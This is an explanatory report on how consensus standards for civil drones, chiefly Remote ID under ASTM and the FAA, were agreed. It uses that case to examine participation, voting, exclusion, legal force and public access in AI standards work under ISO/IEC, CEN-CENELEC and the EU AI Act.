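# How Drone Standards Were Agreed and What They Suggest About AI Safety Standards: Participation, Voting and Exclusion

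## What consensus standards are and who writes them for drones and AI

A technical standard is a document that sets out a common way of making, testing or running something. Standards fix the dimensions of shipping containers, the gauge of railway track and the format of the radio message that identifies a drone in flight. Private organisations write most standards, in committees that draw many of their members from the industries concerned. Such committees have worked on civil drones since the early 2000s and on artificial intelligence (AI) since the late 2010s. Some of the drone standards are in use and already in their second or third edition, while much of the AI work is new or still in draft. The drone work may therefore suggest how the AI work will turn out.

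### Standards and consensus

The most widely used definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2019) defines a standard as a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. It provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, with the aim of an "optimum degree of order in a given context". A company's own safety policy is not a standard in this sense, because no recognised body has approved it and nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

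ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must also have tried to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but consensus "need not imply unanimity". In ISO and IEC committees, the leadership decides which issues are substantial, which interests are important and when opposition is sustained. Objectors have a right to be heard but cannot veto a decision.

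Some scholars use the word "standard" more loosely. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi cite a definition that covers any rule by which an expert body prescribes quality or performance, whether or not the rule has formal standing. This would include the guidance, benchmarks and technical reports of industry groups and government institutes, which in AI often serve the same purpose as formal standards. Roberts and Ziosi still use the ISO/IEC definition because, they argue, the looser one covers too many different things to study at once.

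Standards also differ in the problem they solve. Some let products work together, and companies adopt these without much prompting because incompatible products sell badly. Others limit harm to outsiders, and Roberts and Ziosi observe that companies usually adopt these only under pressure from regulators or customers, or out of concern for their reputation. AI safety standards are almost all in the second group. Drone identification belongs to both groups because it makes pilots accountable and requires every drone and receiver to use the same message format.

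Some of the questions that standards committees settle are both technical and political, such as what counts as automated discrimination or as a safe system. Hennessy and Mügge point out in *European standardization in flux* that lawmakers who leave detail to these committees assume the two kinds of question can be neatly separated.

### The World Trade Organization's principles

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules encourage governments to base their technical regulations on international standards, so it matters which documents count as international. In November 2000 the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade adopted six principles for developing international standards, which ISO/IEC reprint in full. Transparency means standards bodies announce new work early, publish their programmes and give interested parties time to comment in writing. Openness means the relevant bodies of all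 WTO members can join without discrimination and take part at every stage. Impartiality and consensus mean standards bodies favour no supplier, country or region and try to reconcile conflicting views. Effectiveness and relevance mean standards meet real regulatory and market needs without distorting competition, and specify performance rather than design where possible. Coherence means standards bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work. The development dimension requires them to seek practical ways to help developing countries take part.

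In this list, openness means openness to countries, so it does not give a seat to a tenants' association or a two-person drone company. The ISO/IEC guidance to national bodies goes further by recommending that they include small firms and representatives of societal interests, but it does not require this.

The WTO principles also do not name any approved organisation. Weiss (2016), on the website of the American standards body ASTM International, concluded that a standard is international because of the process behind it, not the name of the body that produced it. ASTM has an interest in that reading because companies and individuals join it directly rather than through national delegations. Its drone identification standard includes a statement that the text follows the WTO principles.

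### The bodies at work on drones

Governments do much of the work on drone rules and standards themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency through which 193 states agree standards for international flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US airspace and writes the binding US drone rules. It also convenes aviation rulemaking committees, groups of outside organisations that recommend rules to it. In the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), experts from national aviation authorities draft model requirements that each country may adopt or ignore. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prepares the EU's rules, and two industry-based bodies, EUROCAE and ASD-STAN, write standards to go with them.

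Private American bodies supply much of the technical detail. RTCA, a non-profit organisation, writes minimum performance standards for aviation electronics, including the equipment larger drones use to detect and avoid other aircraft. ASTM International writes standards for thousands of products, and its committee F38 covers unmanned aircraft.

### The bodies at work on AI

SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, has 45 participating countries and 25 observers by Roberts and Ziosi's count. INCITS, a US organization that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits to develop information technology standards, prepares the American position for SC 42. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards meant to fill in the detail of the EU's AI Act. It draws on ISO and IEC texts where they fit.

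Two other organisations are outside the consensus system. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, tests AI models and works with developers on voluntary standards. The Frontier Model Forum is an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes technical reports on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

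### One standard from proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to govern its own AI work. According to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, the project entered its pre-draft stage on 26 August 2020 and its draft stage on 9 November 2022. Publication followed on 18 December 2023, just under 40 months after the pre-draft stage began. The details below come from the current rulebook (ISO/IEC 2026), which is newer than the project, but an older ISO outline has the same sequence of stages.

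A project begins with a proposal that states its scope and justification. National bodies, other committees, a few officials and outside organisations with full liaison status may submit one. A campaign group or start-up without that status has to persuade one of them to submit its proposal. The national members of the committee then vote, normally over 12 weeks, and at least four or five of them must promise to provide experts.

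A concern can first be left out when a committee sets a standard's scope, and widening the scope later takes a new committee decision. Roberts and Ziosi cite an ISO/IEC report on bias in AI, which treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. Someone who objected to an accurate but unjust system would have had little text in the report to argue over.

A working group then writes the draft. Its experts come from national bodies and liaison organisations, and those appointed by a national body act in a personal capacity. Only people on the group's register can take part, though others may attend up to two meetings as guests. The group works on the draft until its members agree, without holding a national ballot.

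Time, money and expertise matter most at this stage. One of the 50 people Roberts and Ziosi interviewed estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the work. Another said that large technology companies pay specialists to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Interviewees said these demands keep away civil society organisations, smaller firms and participants from the Global South. The evidence here is testimony rather than a count of participants, because many standards bodies publish little about who drafted what. Some interviewees also saw a drawback to wider participation, because people who could attend only occasionally reopened questions that the others had nearly settled.

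When the working group has finished, the text goes to the committee's national members for at least eight weeks of comment. The committee must respond to every comment, and the chair judges whether consensus exists. The draft then enters the enquiry stage, when national bodies everywhere have 12 weeks to vote and many of them show it to the public. In Britain, anyone with a free online account could comment on ISO/IEC 42001 until 2 January 2023, less than eight weeks after the enquiry stage began. By then about two-thirds of the project's total time had passed, and the experts had been working on the text for more than two years.

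Only national bodies can vote, so a British charity depends on how the British national body weighs its view. Organisations in liaison can speak and submit comments but cannot vote. Before a committee votes on whether to admit an organisation as a liaison, ISO/IEC consult the national body of its home country. A country that is a participating member may drop to observer if it fails to vote, or if it sends no experts and misses two meetings in a row.

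The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), is dated 22 September 2023. Under the present rules, national bodies have six weeks to accept or reject a final draft by a qualified majority. Nobody can change its technical content at this point. An objector who finds a flaw can vote against the whole document or leave a comment for the next review.

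The last barrier is price. Many published standards are sold, though AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* notes that some bodies give theirs away. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) costs A$242.18. A company can easily afford that, but the price may well deter a volunteer or local journalist who wants to check what a certified firm has promised.

A standards body can also adopt a text that another body has already published. JTC 21 submitted ISO/IEC 42001 to a European enquiry in November 2025, as iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* records, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists a Slovenian edition of the resulting European standard from May 2026. The enquiry gave people who had missed the original consultation another chance to comment, but companies were already using the text.

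ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though they can extend the deadline once, by up to a year. The limit helps prevent endless drafting, but it also favours people who can work on the text from the start.

### Remote ID, the main drone case

Remote ID is a drone's transmission of its identity and location while it flies. ASTM International compared it to a car's licence plate because a bystander or police officer can read the number while the operator's personal details stay private. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Remote ID and Tracking* (2019), numbered F3411, covers two methods of Remote ID.

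With Broadcast Remote ID, a drone sends its identification data by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. The data travel inside the short advertising messages that both technologies already use to let devices find each other, so a phone can read the data without connecting to the drone. This works without mobile coverage, but only near the drone.

Network Remote ID runs over the internet. The drone or its control system stays connected to a service company, which holds the flight's data. When someone views an area in an app, a second company finds every service company with flights there, collects their data and passes it to the app. The network method can also include a model aircraft with no transmitter, if its operator reports in advance where and when it will fly. The app then shows a block of airspace instead of a moving point. This method depends on an internet connection and on companies willing to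 run the service, so the two methods place the burden on different people.

F3411 went through a different process from ISO/IEC 42001. According to ASTM International's *Balloting Sequence and Requirements* (2022), a task group writes the draft. People who are not ASTM members may join this group, but it holds no official votes, so they can help write the text without having an official vote on it. The draft then goes to a subcommittee ballot, which lasts at least 30 days, and to a main committee ballot. Finally, a separate ASTM committee checks that negative votes were handled according to procedure.

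ASTM approved F3411 on 1 December 2019 and published it in February 2020, priced at US$85, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ASTM International publishes standards for remote ID and tracking of drones*. The FAA had not yet issued its final rule, and ASTM said in Unmanned Airspace's *ASTMI reports progress on revised remote ID* that it had published early at the agency's request. A later edition, ASTM International's *ASTM F3411-22a* (2022), followed in July 2022. Two years later the subcommittee opened another revision. ASTM International's *Revision of F3411-22a Standard Specification for Remote ID and Tracking* (2024) says this was because data from the field had pointed to improvements "and even corrections". A committee can therefore revise a published standard in response to experience in use, provided somebody is collecting the data.

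### What "precedent" means here

The drone record is a precedent for AI only in the everyday sense of an earlier case that gives evidence about what can happen when companies, officials and outsiders negotiate a technical text. Unlike common-law courts, which may have to follow earlier rulings, standards committees are not bound by one another's decisions. SC 42 is free to ignore everything F38 did, and the FAA's decisions bind no AI regulator.

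The drone evidence is more relevant to AI on some points than on others. ASTM and ISO both let some people speak who cannot vote, so the experience of such people in the drone work is directly relevant to AI. Agreeing on a radio format that any phone can read has no close counterpart in AI safety, so success there is weaker evidence. Remote ID is also a single case, and some of its results may be due more to aviation, or to the particular firms involved, than to how the committees worked.

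## How governments commission standards and give them legal force

A government can shape a standard without drafting any of it. A legislature or ministry may ask for a standard before work begins and set out what it should cover, and a regulator may give the finished text legal effect. Remote ID and the EU's AI standards had both kinds of government backing. No government commissioned ISO/IEC 42001, and no general law obliges companies to follow it.

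### Section 2202 and the request for Remote ID

In section 2202 of the FAA Extension, Safety, and Security Act of 2016, the US Congress instructed the FAA to convene industry stakeholders and help them develop consensus standards for identifying drones, and their owners and operators, from a distance. The agency had to consult RTCA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement institute. It had one year to report to Congress on any standards developed, and a year from the report to issue rules or guidance based on them. *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (Pillard, 2022), an appeals court ruling on the finished Remote ID rule, traced the rule to this section.

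Congress had expected a standard first and a rule soon afterwards, but the two overlapped and both came late. Maxwell (2022) recounts the sequence in ASTM's magazine. An aviation rulemaking committee's report came out in December 2017, ASTM assembled its Remote ID work group about six months later, and the first version of F3411 appeared in December 2019. The FAA proposed its own rule on December 31, 2019 and issued the final rule in January 2021, about two and a half years later than the timetable in section 2202 implied.

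Congress settled some questions in Section 2202 before any committee met. It asked how to identify drones, so a hobbyist who believed small drones needed no identification could not win that argument in a standards committee. It also named industry as the group to convene, without mentioning privacy organisations, local governments or flying clubs, though the FAA was free to invite them. People outside the committees could also comment on the proposed rule, and the FAA received about 53,000 comments. Congress's narrow request therefore limited what the standard could do more than it limited the wider debate.

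### Means of compliance under Part 89

The final rule is Part 89 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It lists what a drone must transmit and how well the equipment must perform, but leaves the radio protocol and test methods to a "means of compliance", a method the FAA accepts for meeting the rule. Anyone may submit one. Once the FAA has accepted it, a manufacturer can use it to design and test a drone, then file a declaration of compliance with the agency.

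F3411 could not serve as a means of compliance by itself. ASTM had written it for aviation authorities anywhere in the world, and Part 89 went further than the 2019 edition on several points, including tamper resistance, a self-test before flight and an emergency status signal. Gabriel Cox, the Intel engineer who chaired the ASTM work group, told Maxwell that without a shared method, each manufacturer would have had to write a means of compliance for each product and persuade the FAA to accept it before declaring anything compliant. Cox expected a common text to save large manufacturers work and help smaller ones compete.

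That common text is F3586-22, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Remote ID Means of Compliance to Federal Aviation Administration*, which describes itself as an "overlay" on F3411-22a. The 19-page document makes some optional parts of F3411 compulsory, replaces some values and adds requirements and tests. For example, F3411 offers four broadcast methods and one network method, while F3586-22 requires broadcast by Bluetooth 5 or Wi-Fi Beacon. A drone with built-in Remote ID may transmit a session identifier instead of its serial number, but only if a system accepted by the FAA lets authorised parties, and no one else, trace the identifier to the serial number.

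The FAA accepted F3586-22 in August 2022, about five weeks before manufacturers had to comply. The standard is still optional in law, but a small company that disliked it would have had to develop an alternative and get the FAA to accept it in very little time. Most of the choices in F3586-22 therefore probably had the effect of rules.

The ASTM committee could not decide some questions. Part 89 lets people fly drones without Remote ID inside FAA-recognized identification areas, sites that clubs and schools can apply for. ASTM left these areas out of F3586-22 because they are a way to avoid the technical requirements, so a model aircraft club that wanted more sites or easier applications had nothing to vote on. Supporters of Network Remote ID were in a similar position because the FAA had already dropped the network requirement from its final rule.

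### Drone classes in the European Union

The EU regulates small drones as products. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945 sorts them into classes from C0 to C6, and the class on a drone's label helps determine where its owner may fly it. C0 drones weigh less than 250 grams and C2 drones less than 4 kilograms, while C3 and C4 drones can weigh up to 25 kilograms. The regulation sets requirements for each class, and ASD-STAN writes the EN 4709 standards, which supply the technical detail. Drones in most classes must have direct remote identification, the EU's name for Broadcast Remote ID.

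If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its drone is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A maker of C0 or C4 drones may also carry out its own conformity assessment if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs an outside body. Makers of C1, C2 and C3 drones need an outside body even if they apply the standards.

The EU classes also show how a regulation can make standards committees consider the interests of people who aren't on them. People who live under a flight path seldom sit on aviation standards committees, but the regulation sets maximum noise levels for C1 and C2 drones, so any standard that supports these classes has to address noise.

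### What ICAO's drone standards cover

ICAO's standards bind governments, which then write them into national law. For drones, ICAO has concentrated on certified, remotely piloted aircraft that cross borders under instrument flight rules, as airliners do. It leaves small drones that stay within one country to national regulators, and publishes model regulations that countries may copy. The camera and delivery drones that most people encounter are therefore largely outside ICAO's binding standards.

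A government can also depart from a standard that does apply. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that established ICAO, a state that finds it impracticable to comply must notify ICAO of the difference between its practice and the standard. A state that does not adjust its rules to match an amended standard has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then informs the other members. The state does not need their approval, but they do not have to recognise certificates it issues under requirements weaker than ICAO's minimum.

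Only governments can file a difference, so a drone company or residents' group that dislikes an ICAO standard has to persuade its own government to file one.

### The European Commission's request for AI standards

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023 (request M/593), more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. EU law allows the two organisations to refuse such requests, but they accepted this one, with a deadline of April 2025, according to slides from JTC 21 in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

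By September 2024 CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. The Commission issued a new request, M/613, in June 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls it an amendment, although in law it repealed and replaced M/593. The JTC 21 slides give the new deadline as August 2026, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gives 31 August 2025, which would have left CEN and CENELEC only ten weeks.

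The Commission updated the request to match the final AI Act but kept its ten subjects:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after a product goes on sale
- conformity assessment

All ten concern high-risk AI systems, the category with the most detailed product requirements in the AI Act. High-risk systems include AI used for recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products.

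The Commission also limited how far JTC 21 could borrow from ISO and IEC. Under M/613, JTC 21 may base a standard on an international text only if that text is compatible with the purpose and approach of the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet this condition. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act understand risk differently and that their management systems serve different purposes. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not give a company the presumption that it meets the Act's quality management requirements, and JTC 21 had to write a separate standard, EN 18286.

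Commission officials remained involved while JTC 21 worked. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, seven were registered as observers, who attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but have no vote and do not write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail, and with how they fitted together. Such a review gives the Commission considerable influence, because a committee that ignores its comments risks producing a standard that the Commission will not cite.

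### Concerns outside the request

Participants in JTC 21 can argue about how to test an AI system's accuracy or how a human should supervise it. The AI Act determines whether anyone may sell the system at all, since it bans some practices and permits others. A campaigner who opposes the use of AI in hiring, for instance, could not get it banned through the committee, even by winning every technical argument there.

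Harm from how a customer uses a system is also hard to cover in these standards. In M/613 the Commission asks for standards that reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights arising from a system's design and development, in view of its intended purpose. This gives rights organisations a basis for commenting on drafts, but it is less useful to someone whose employer bought a well-designed system and used it badly. The AI Act has separate duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, including an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights for some of them, but that assessment is not among the ten subjects. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists a JTC 21 draft on impact assessment for fundamental rights. The draft is for a technical report rather than a standard, so following it would not create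 a presumption of conformity.

Drones are another gap, because the AI Act leaves AI in civil aviation, including AI that controls a drone, mainly to aviation law. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules. Someone worried about autonomous drones would therefore do better to follow EASA and the aviation standards bodies than JTC 21.

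A narrow scope also has advantages. JTC 21 took longer than planned even with ten subjects, and adding general-purpose models or the duties of users would probably have delayed it further. The excluded groups can still raise their concerns with the legislature, with regulators or in the drafting of the code of practice, but each has its own timetable and rules, and a small organisation may be able to follow only one.

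### Presumption of conformity and the new dates

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, if a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system must show that it does not conform. A company may use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the law.

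A published standard has this effect only if the Commission cites it. The Commission first checks the standard against the request and the Act, and can decline to cite it if it finds it inadequate. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to legal requirements. Article 41 also allows the Commission to write its own common specifications, though it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to.

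EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to go through the whole process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026 as the first published standard supporting the Act. Digital Policy Alert's entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it. A company that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but still has to show that it meets the Act's other requirements, including those on data and human oversight. In July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, datasets and cybersecurity as drafts.

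The delay led EU lawmakers to postpone the high-risk rules through Regulation 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Duties under the AI Act | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
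| High-risk AI in products under Annex I, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late, but they also cited the slow appointment of national authorities and the lack of other guidance. The people those rules were meant to protect will wait another 12 to 16 months, in part because private committees needed more time. When a legal duty depends on an unfinished standard, anyone who benefits from delay has a reason not to hurry, but nothing in the Commission's or JTC 21's accounts suggests that anyone stalled on purpose. JTC 21's slides attribute the delay to technical complexity, the effort of reaching consensus and the large number of experts who were new to drafting standards.

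### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Frontier AI companies mostly fall under a different part of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models. Article 40 would also allow harmonised standards for these models, but the Commission did not request any in M/593 or M/613.

Timing explains much of this. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and M/593 followed that proposal's structure. Lawmakers added the chapter during negotiations. Its duties applied from August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 had taken more than three years to write. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice, which drafters outside the standards bodies could finish sooner.

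The code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. A company can rely on it to show that it meets its duties, but lawmakers stated in Regulation 2026/1744 that such codes have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity. They also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through an implementing act. As a result, a company selling AI for recruitment may eventually have stronger legal protection than a company with a frontier model, although the frontier company received its guidance much earlier.

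### US state laws and the federal framework

American AI laws refer to standards more loosely. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Each developer must describe in its framework its approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. SB 53 does not name a standard or offer a presumption of compliance for following one. A standard can still gain legal force if a developer commits to it in its framework, because the developer must then follow it.

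SB 53 has one provision that resembles a means of compliance. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer may then follow the federal document instead, but only for incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). These audits may create demand for a common standard, because if auditors can check only whether a company has kept its own promises, a company that promised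 little will pass easily.

At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare, a legal publication, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the government was running a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models until 1 July. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November. The FAA, by contrast, published the rule it used to judge each means of compliance, so outsiders could at least see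 what a drone standard had to achieve.

### Who can contest a finished standard

In the EU, member states and the European Parliament can file a formal objection to a harmonised standard that they think does not fully meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. Companies, trade unions and private citizens cannot file an objection. They can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but after that they need a member state or the Parliament to object on their behalf.

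A state that formally objects to a harmonised standard is asking the Commission to change the standard's status across the whole EU, whereas a state can file an ICAO difference alone and changes only its own position by doing so. If the objection fails, the state's own authorities must still apply the presumption.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute about building materials, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so national courts can ask the Court what such a standard means. The Court based its ruling partly on the Commission's close supervision of the standards bodies, and critics of the AI standards process have used this reasoning.

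Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the European Commission did not ensure openness and accountability in the AI standards work. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents. The Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process and check the results, but said that the standards bodies were responsible for technical content and that it did not hold the affiliations. It also argued that drafts and minutes were not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. Outsiders may therefore have to contest a standard without knowing who employed the people who wrote it.

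In the United States, an opponent of a standard can sue the agency that relies on it. Tyler Brennan, a drone user and retailer, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the Remote ID rule, arguing that it amounted to constant warrantless surveillance and that the FAA had made procedural errors. The court rejected the case in July 2022. It held that people flying drones in the open air could not reasonably expect their location to stay private, and that the FAA had consulted RTCA, NIST and industry as Congress required. It left open a future challenge by someone harmed by a particular use of the data. Because Brennan challenged the FAA's rule, the case did not test whether F3411 or F3586-22 was a good standard. A more direct option for someone with a technical objection is to submit a rival means of compliance, though few individuals could afford to develop one.

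### Whether the public can read the standards

Standards bodies have traditionally claimed copyright in their texts and sold them, even when a law refers to them. American and European courts have weakened this practice in recent years but have not abolished the copyright.

The main EU case began when two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards and it refused. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal because it found an overriding public interest in disclosure. The ruling threatened an important source of income for the standards bodies, according to Fortuna's *Court ruling casts doubt on blocs standards bodies funding* (2024). The Court did not go as far as its Advocate General, who had proposed that harmonised standards should have no copyright protection. CEN-CENELEC welcomed that restraint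 in *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024).

A second judgment, on 21 April 2026, extended the principle to some international standards. It concerned ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions that an EU directive refers to. The public must have free access to such standards through a general, effective and non-discriminatory system, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-155/24, Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (2026) notes that the Court again did not rule on copyright. ISO and IEC have taken the Commission to court over the disclosure of their texts. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025) records their complaint that the Commission failed to consult them. The outcome could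 matter for AI because JTC 21 adopts some ISO and IEC standards.

National standards bodies have read the 2024 ruling narrowly. *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, reports that 3,614 of the 24,982 European standards under CEN and CENELEC were harmonised in early 2026. DIN, the German national body, offered 446 of them free to read online, but users have to pay to download or print them. Slovenia, by contrast, uses public money to make harmonised standards free.

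The European Commission accepts that it must disclose a harmonised standard once it has cited it, so anyone can now ask it for the AI standard EN 18286. iTeh Standards' catalogue page *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers the same text for sale. The public has no such right to the standards that JTC 21 is still drafting, although national bodies make them available during the enquiry. A journalist who wants to know what changed between the enquiry and the final text may have to wait until the Commission has decided to cite the standard.

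American courts have reached a similar position through fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a non-profit could post standards online once governments had incorporated them into law. In April 2026, an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against ASTM in a dispute with UpCodes, an online service that publishes building codes. KAN says the standards in that case largely lose their copyright once a state adopts them word for word, but it also reports that the court relied on fair use, which leaves the copyright in place.

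These rulings may not help someone who wants to read F3586-22, because they concern standards that a law incorporates and so makes binding. Part 89 incorporates a standard for drone serial numbers in this way, but the FAA accepted F3586-22 separately, as one possible way to comply. ASTM could therefore argue that F3586-22 never became law. ASTM sells the document, which reprints parts of the FAA's rule that are free to read elsewhere.

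## Who took part in setting drone standards

People joined the work on Remote ID in different ways. The FAA chose the members of its 2017 committee, while ASTM accepted anyone who paid a small annual fee. At ICAO and JARUS, governments nominated most of the experts. Drone companies were prominent in the American groups, and the FAA's 2017 committee had no member from a privacy organisation.

### The FAA's 2017 committee on drone identification

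The FAA set up this aviation rulemaking committee in May 2017, about a year before ASTM assembled its Remote ID work group. Under the FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2017), the director of the agency's drone office co-chaired the committee and chose its members, its industry co-chair and the heads of its three working groups.

The charter provided for a membership balanced in viewpoints and interests, but its selection criteria were narrower. The FAA looked for people who knew drone technology and operations, airborne electronics, aircraft registration, electronic data capture, law enforcement or public safety. It also wanted experience with manufacturing, consensus standards, consumer product testing and performance-based rules, which set a result and leave the method open. The criteria did not include knowledge of privacy or data protection, so a privacy specialist would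 have had to qualify on other grounds.

The FAA asked the committee to identify and compare the available technologies, to set out what police, homeland defence and national security agencies needed, and to judge whether the technologies were affordable and would meet the needs of police and air traffic controllers. The FAA's web page for the committee, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Identification and Tracking ARC*, gives its purpose as bringing emerging technologies and law enforcement together to discuss security-sensitive issues. The committee's membership fits these tasks, none of which concerned the effect of identification on pilots' privacy.

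A list dated 18 June 2017 names 74 members, and the list in the committee's final report differs from it by one name. The table below counts each entry on the June list once, under its main line of business. Trade associations are grouped with the companies they represent, and joint entries are classified by the first name listed.

| Group | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Drone companies and their trade associations | 22 | DJI, Amazon Prime Air, AirMap |
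| Traditional aviation, including airports | 15 | Air Line Pilots Association, GE Aviation |
| Police and public safety | 12 | New York City Police Department |
| Telecoms, electronics and software | 9 | AT&T, Intel, Qualcomm |
| Other industries and business services | 6 | BNSF Railway, Ford, the Toy Association |
| Standards bodies | 4 | ASTM, IEEE, RTCA, SAE |
| Research organisations | 3 | MITRE, the Brookings Institution |
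| Associations of state governments and officials | 2 | National Governors Association |
| Model flying | 1 | Academy of Model Aeronautics |
| Privacy, civil liberties and consumer groups | 0 | |

Some entries could fit in other groups. Intel made drones as well as chips, and the Consumer Technology Association, listed here under electronics, also publishes the serial number standard that Part 89 incorporates. The first row includes four little-known firms (Farris Technology, Hangar51, Just Innovation and SkyPod USA) on the assumption that they were drone businesses. Verizon had two seats, one of them through its drone software subsidiary Skyward. Hobbyists may also have been represented a second time, in the joint entry "Ariascend/DUGN", since DUGN probably stands for the Drone User Group Network, an association of local drone clubs. Moving these entries would change several totals slightly,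 but the table would still have no privacy group.

The model flyers' experience suggests that counting seats is a poor measure of influence. The Academy of Model Aeronautics had one seat out of 74. Yet, according to Unmanned Aerial's *FAA Releases UAS Remote ID, Tracking Report; Groups Dissent*, one of the options the committee gave the FAA would have exempted model aircraft from Remote ID altogether, despite formal dissent from the Commercial Drone Alliance and nine other members. Section 336 of a 2012 act strengthened the academy's position, because it then restricted the FAA's power to make rules for model aircraft. Even so, the academy's government affairs director, Chad Budreau, said that tracking made sense "at some level", depending on how sophisticated and capable the drone was.

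Privacy groups had no seat on the committee and no statute like section 336. According to the committee's final report, some members noted that privacy experts had not been specifically engaged. The committee recommended that the FAA review privacy with such experts and other federal agencies, and that only people the FAA had authorised, such as police, should be able to see personal details. Members with no privacy brief therefore did propose a real protection. But the committee also recommended collecting a unique identifier, tracking information and the identities of the owner and pilot, so experts consulted afterwards would mainly be discussing who could see the data rather than whether to collect it.

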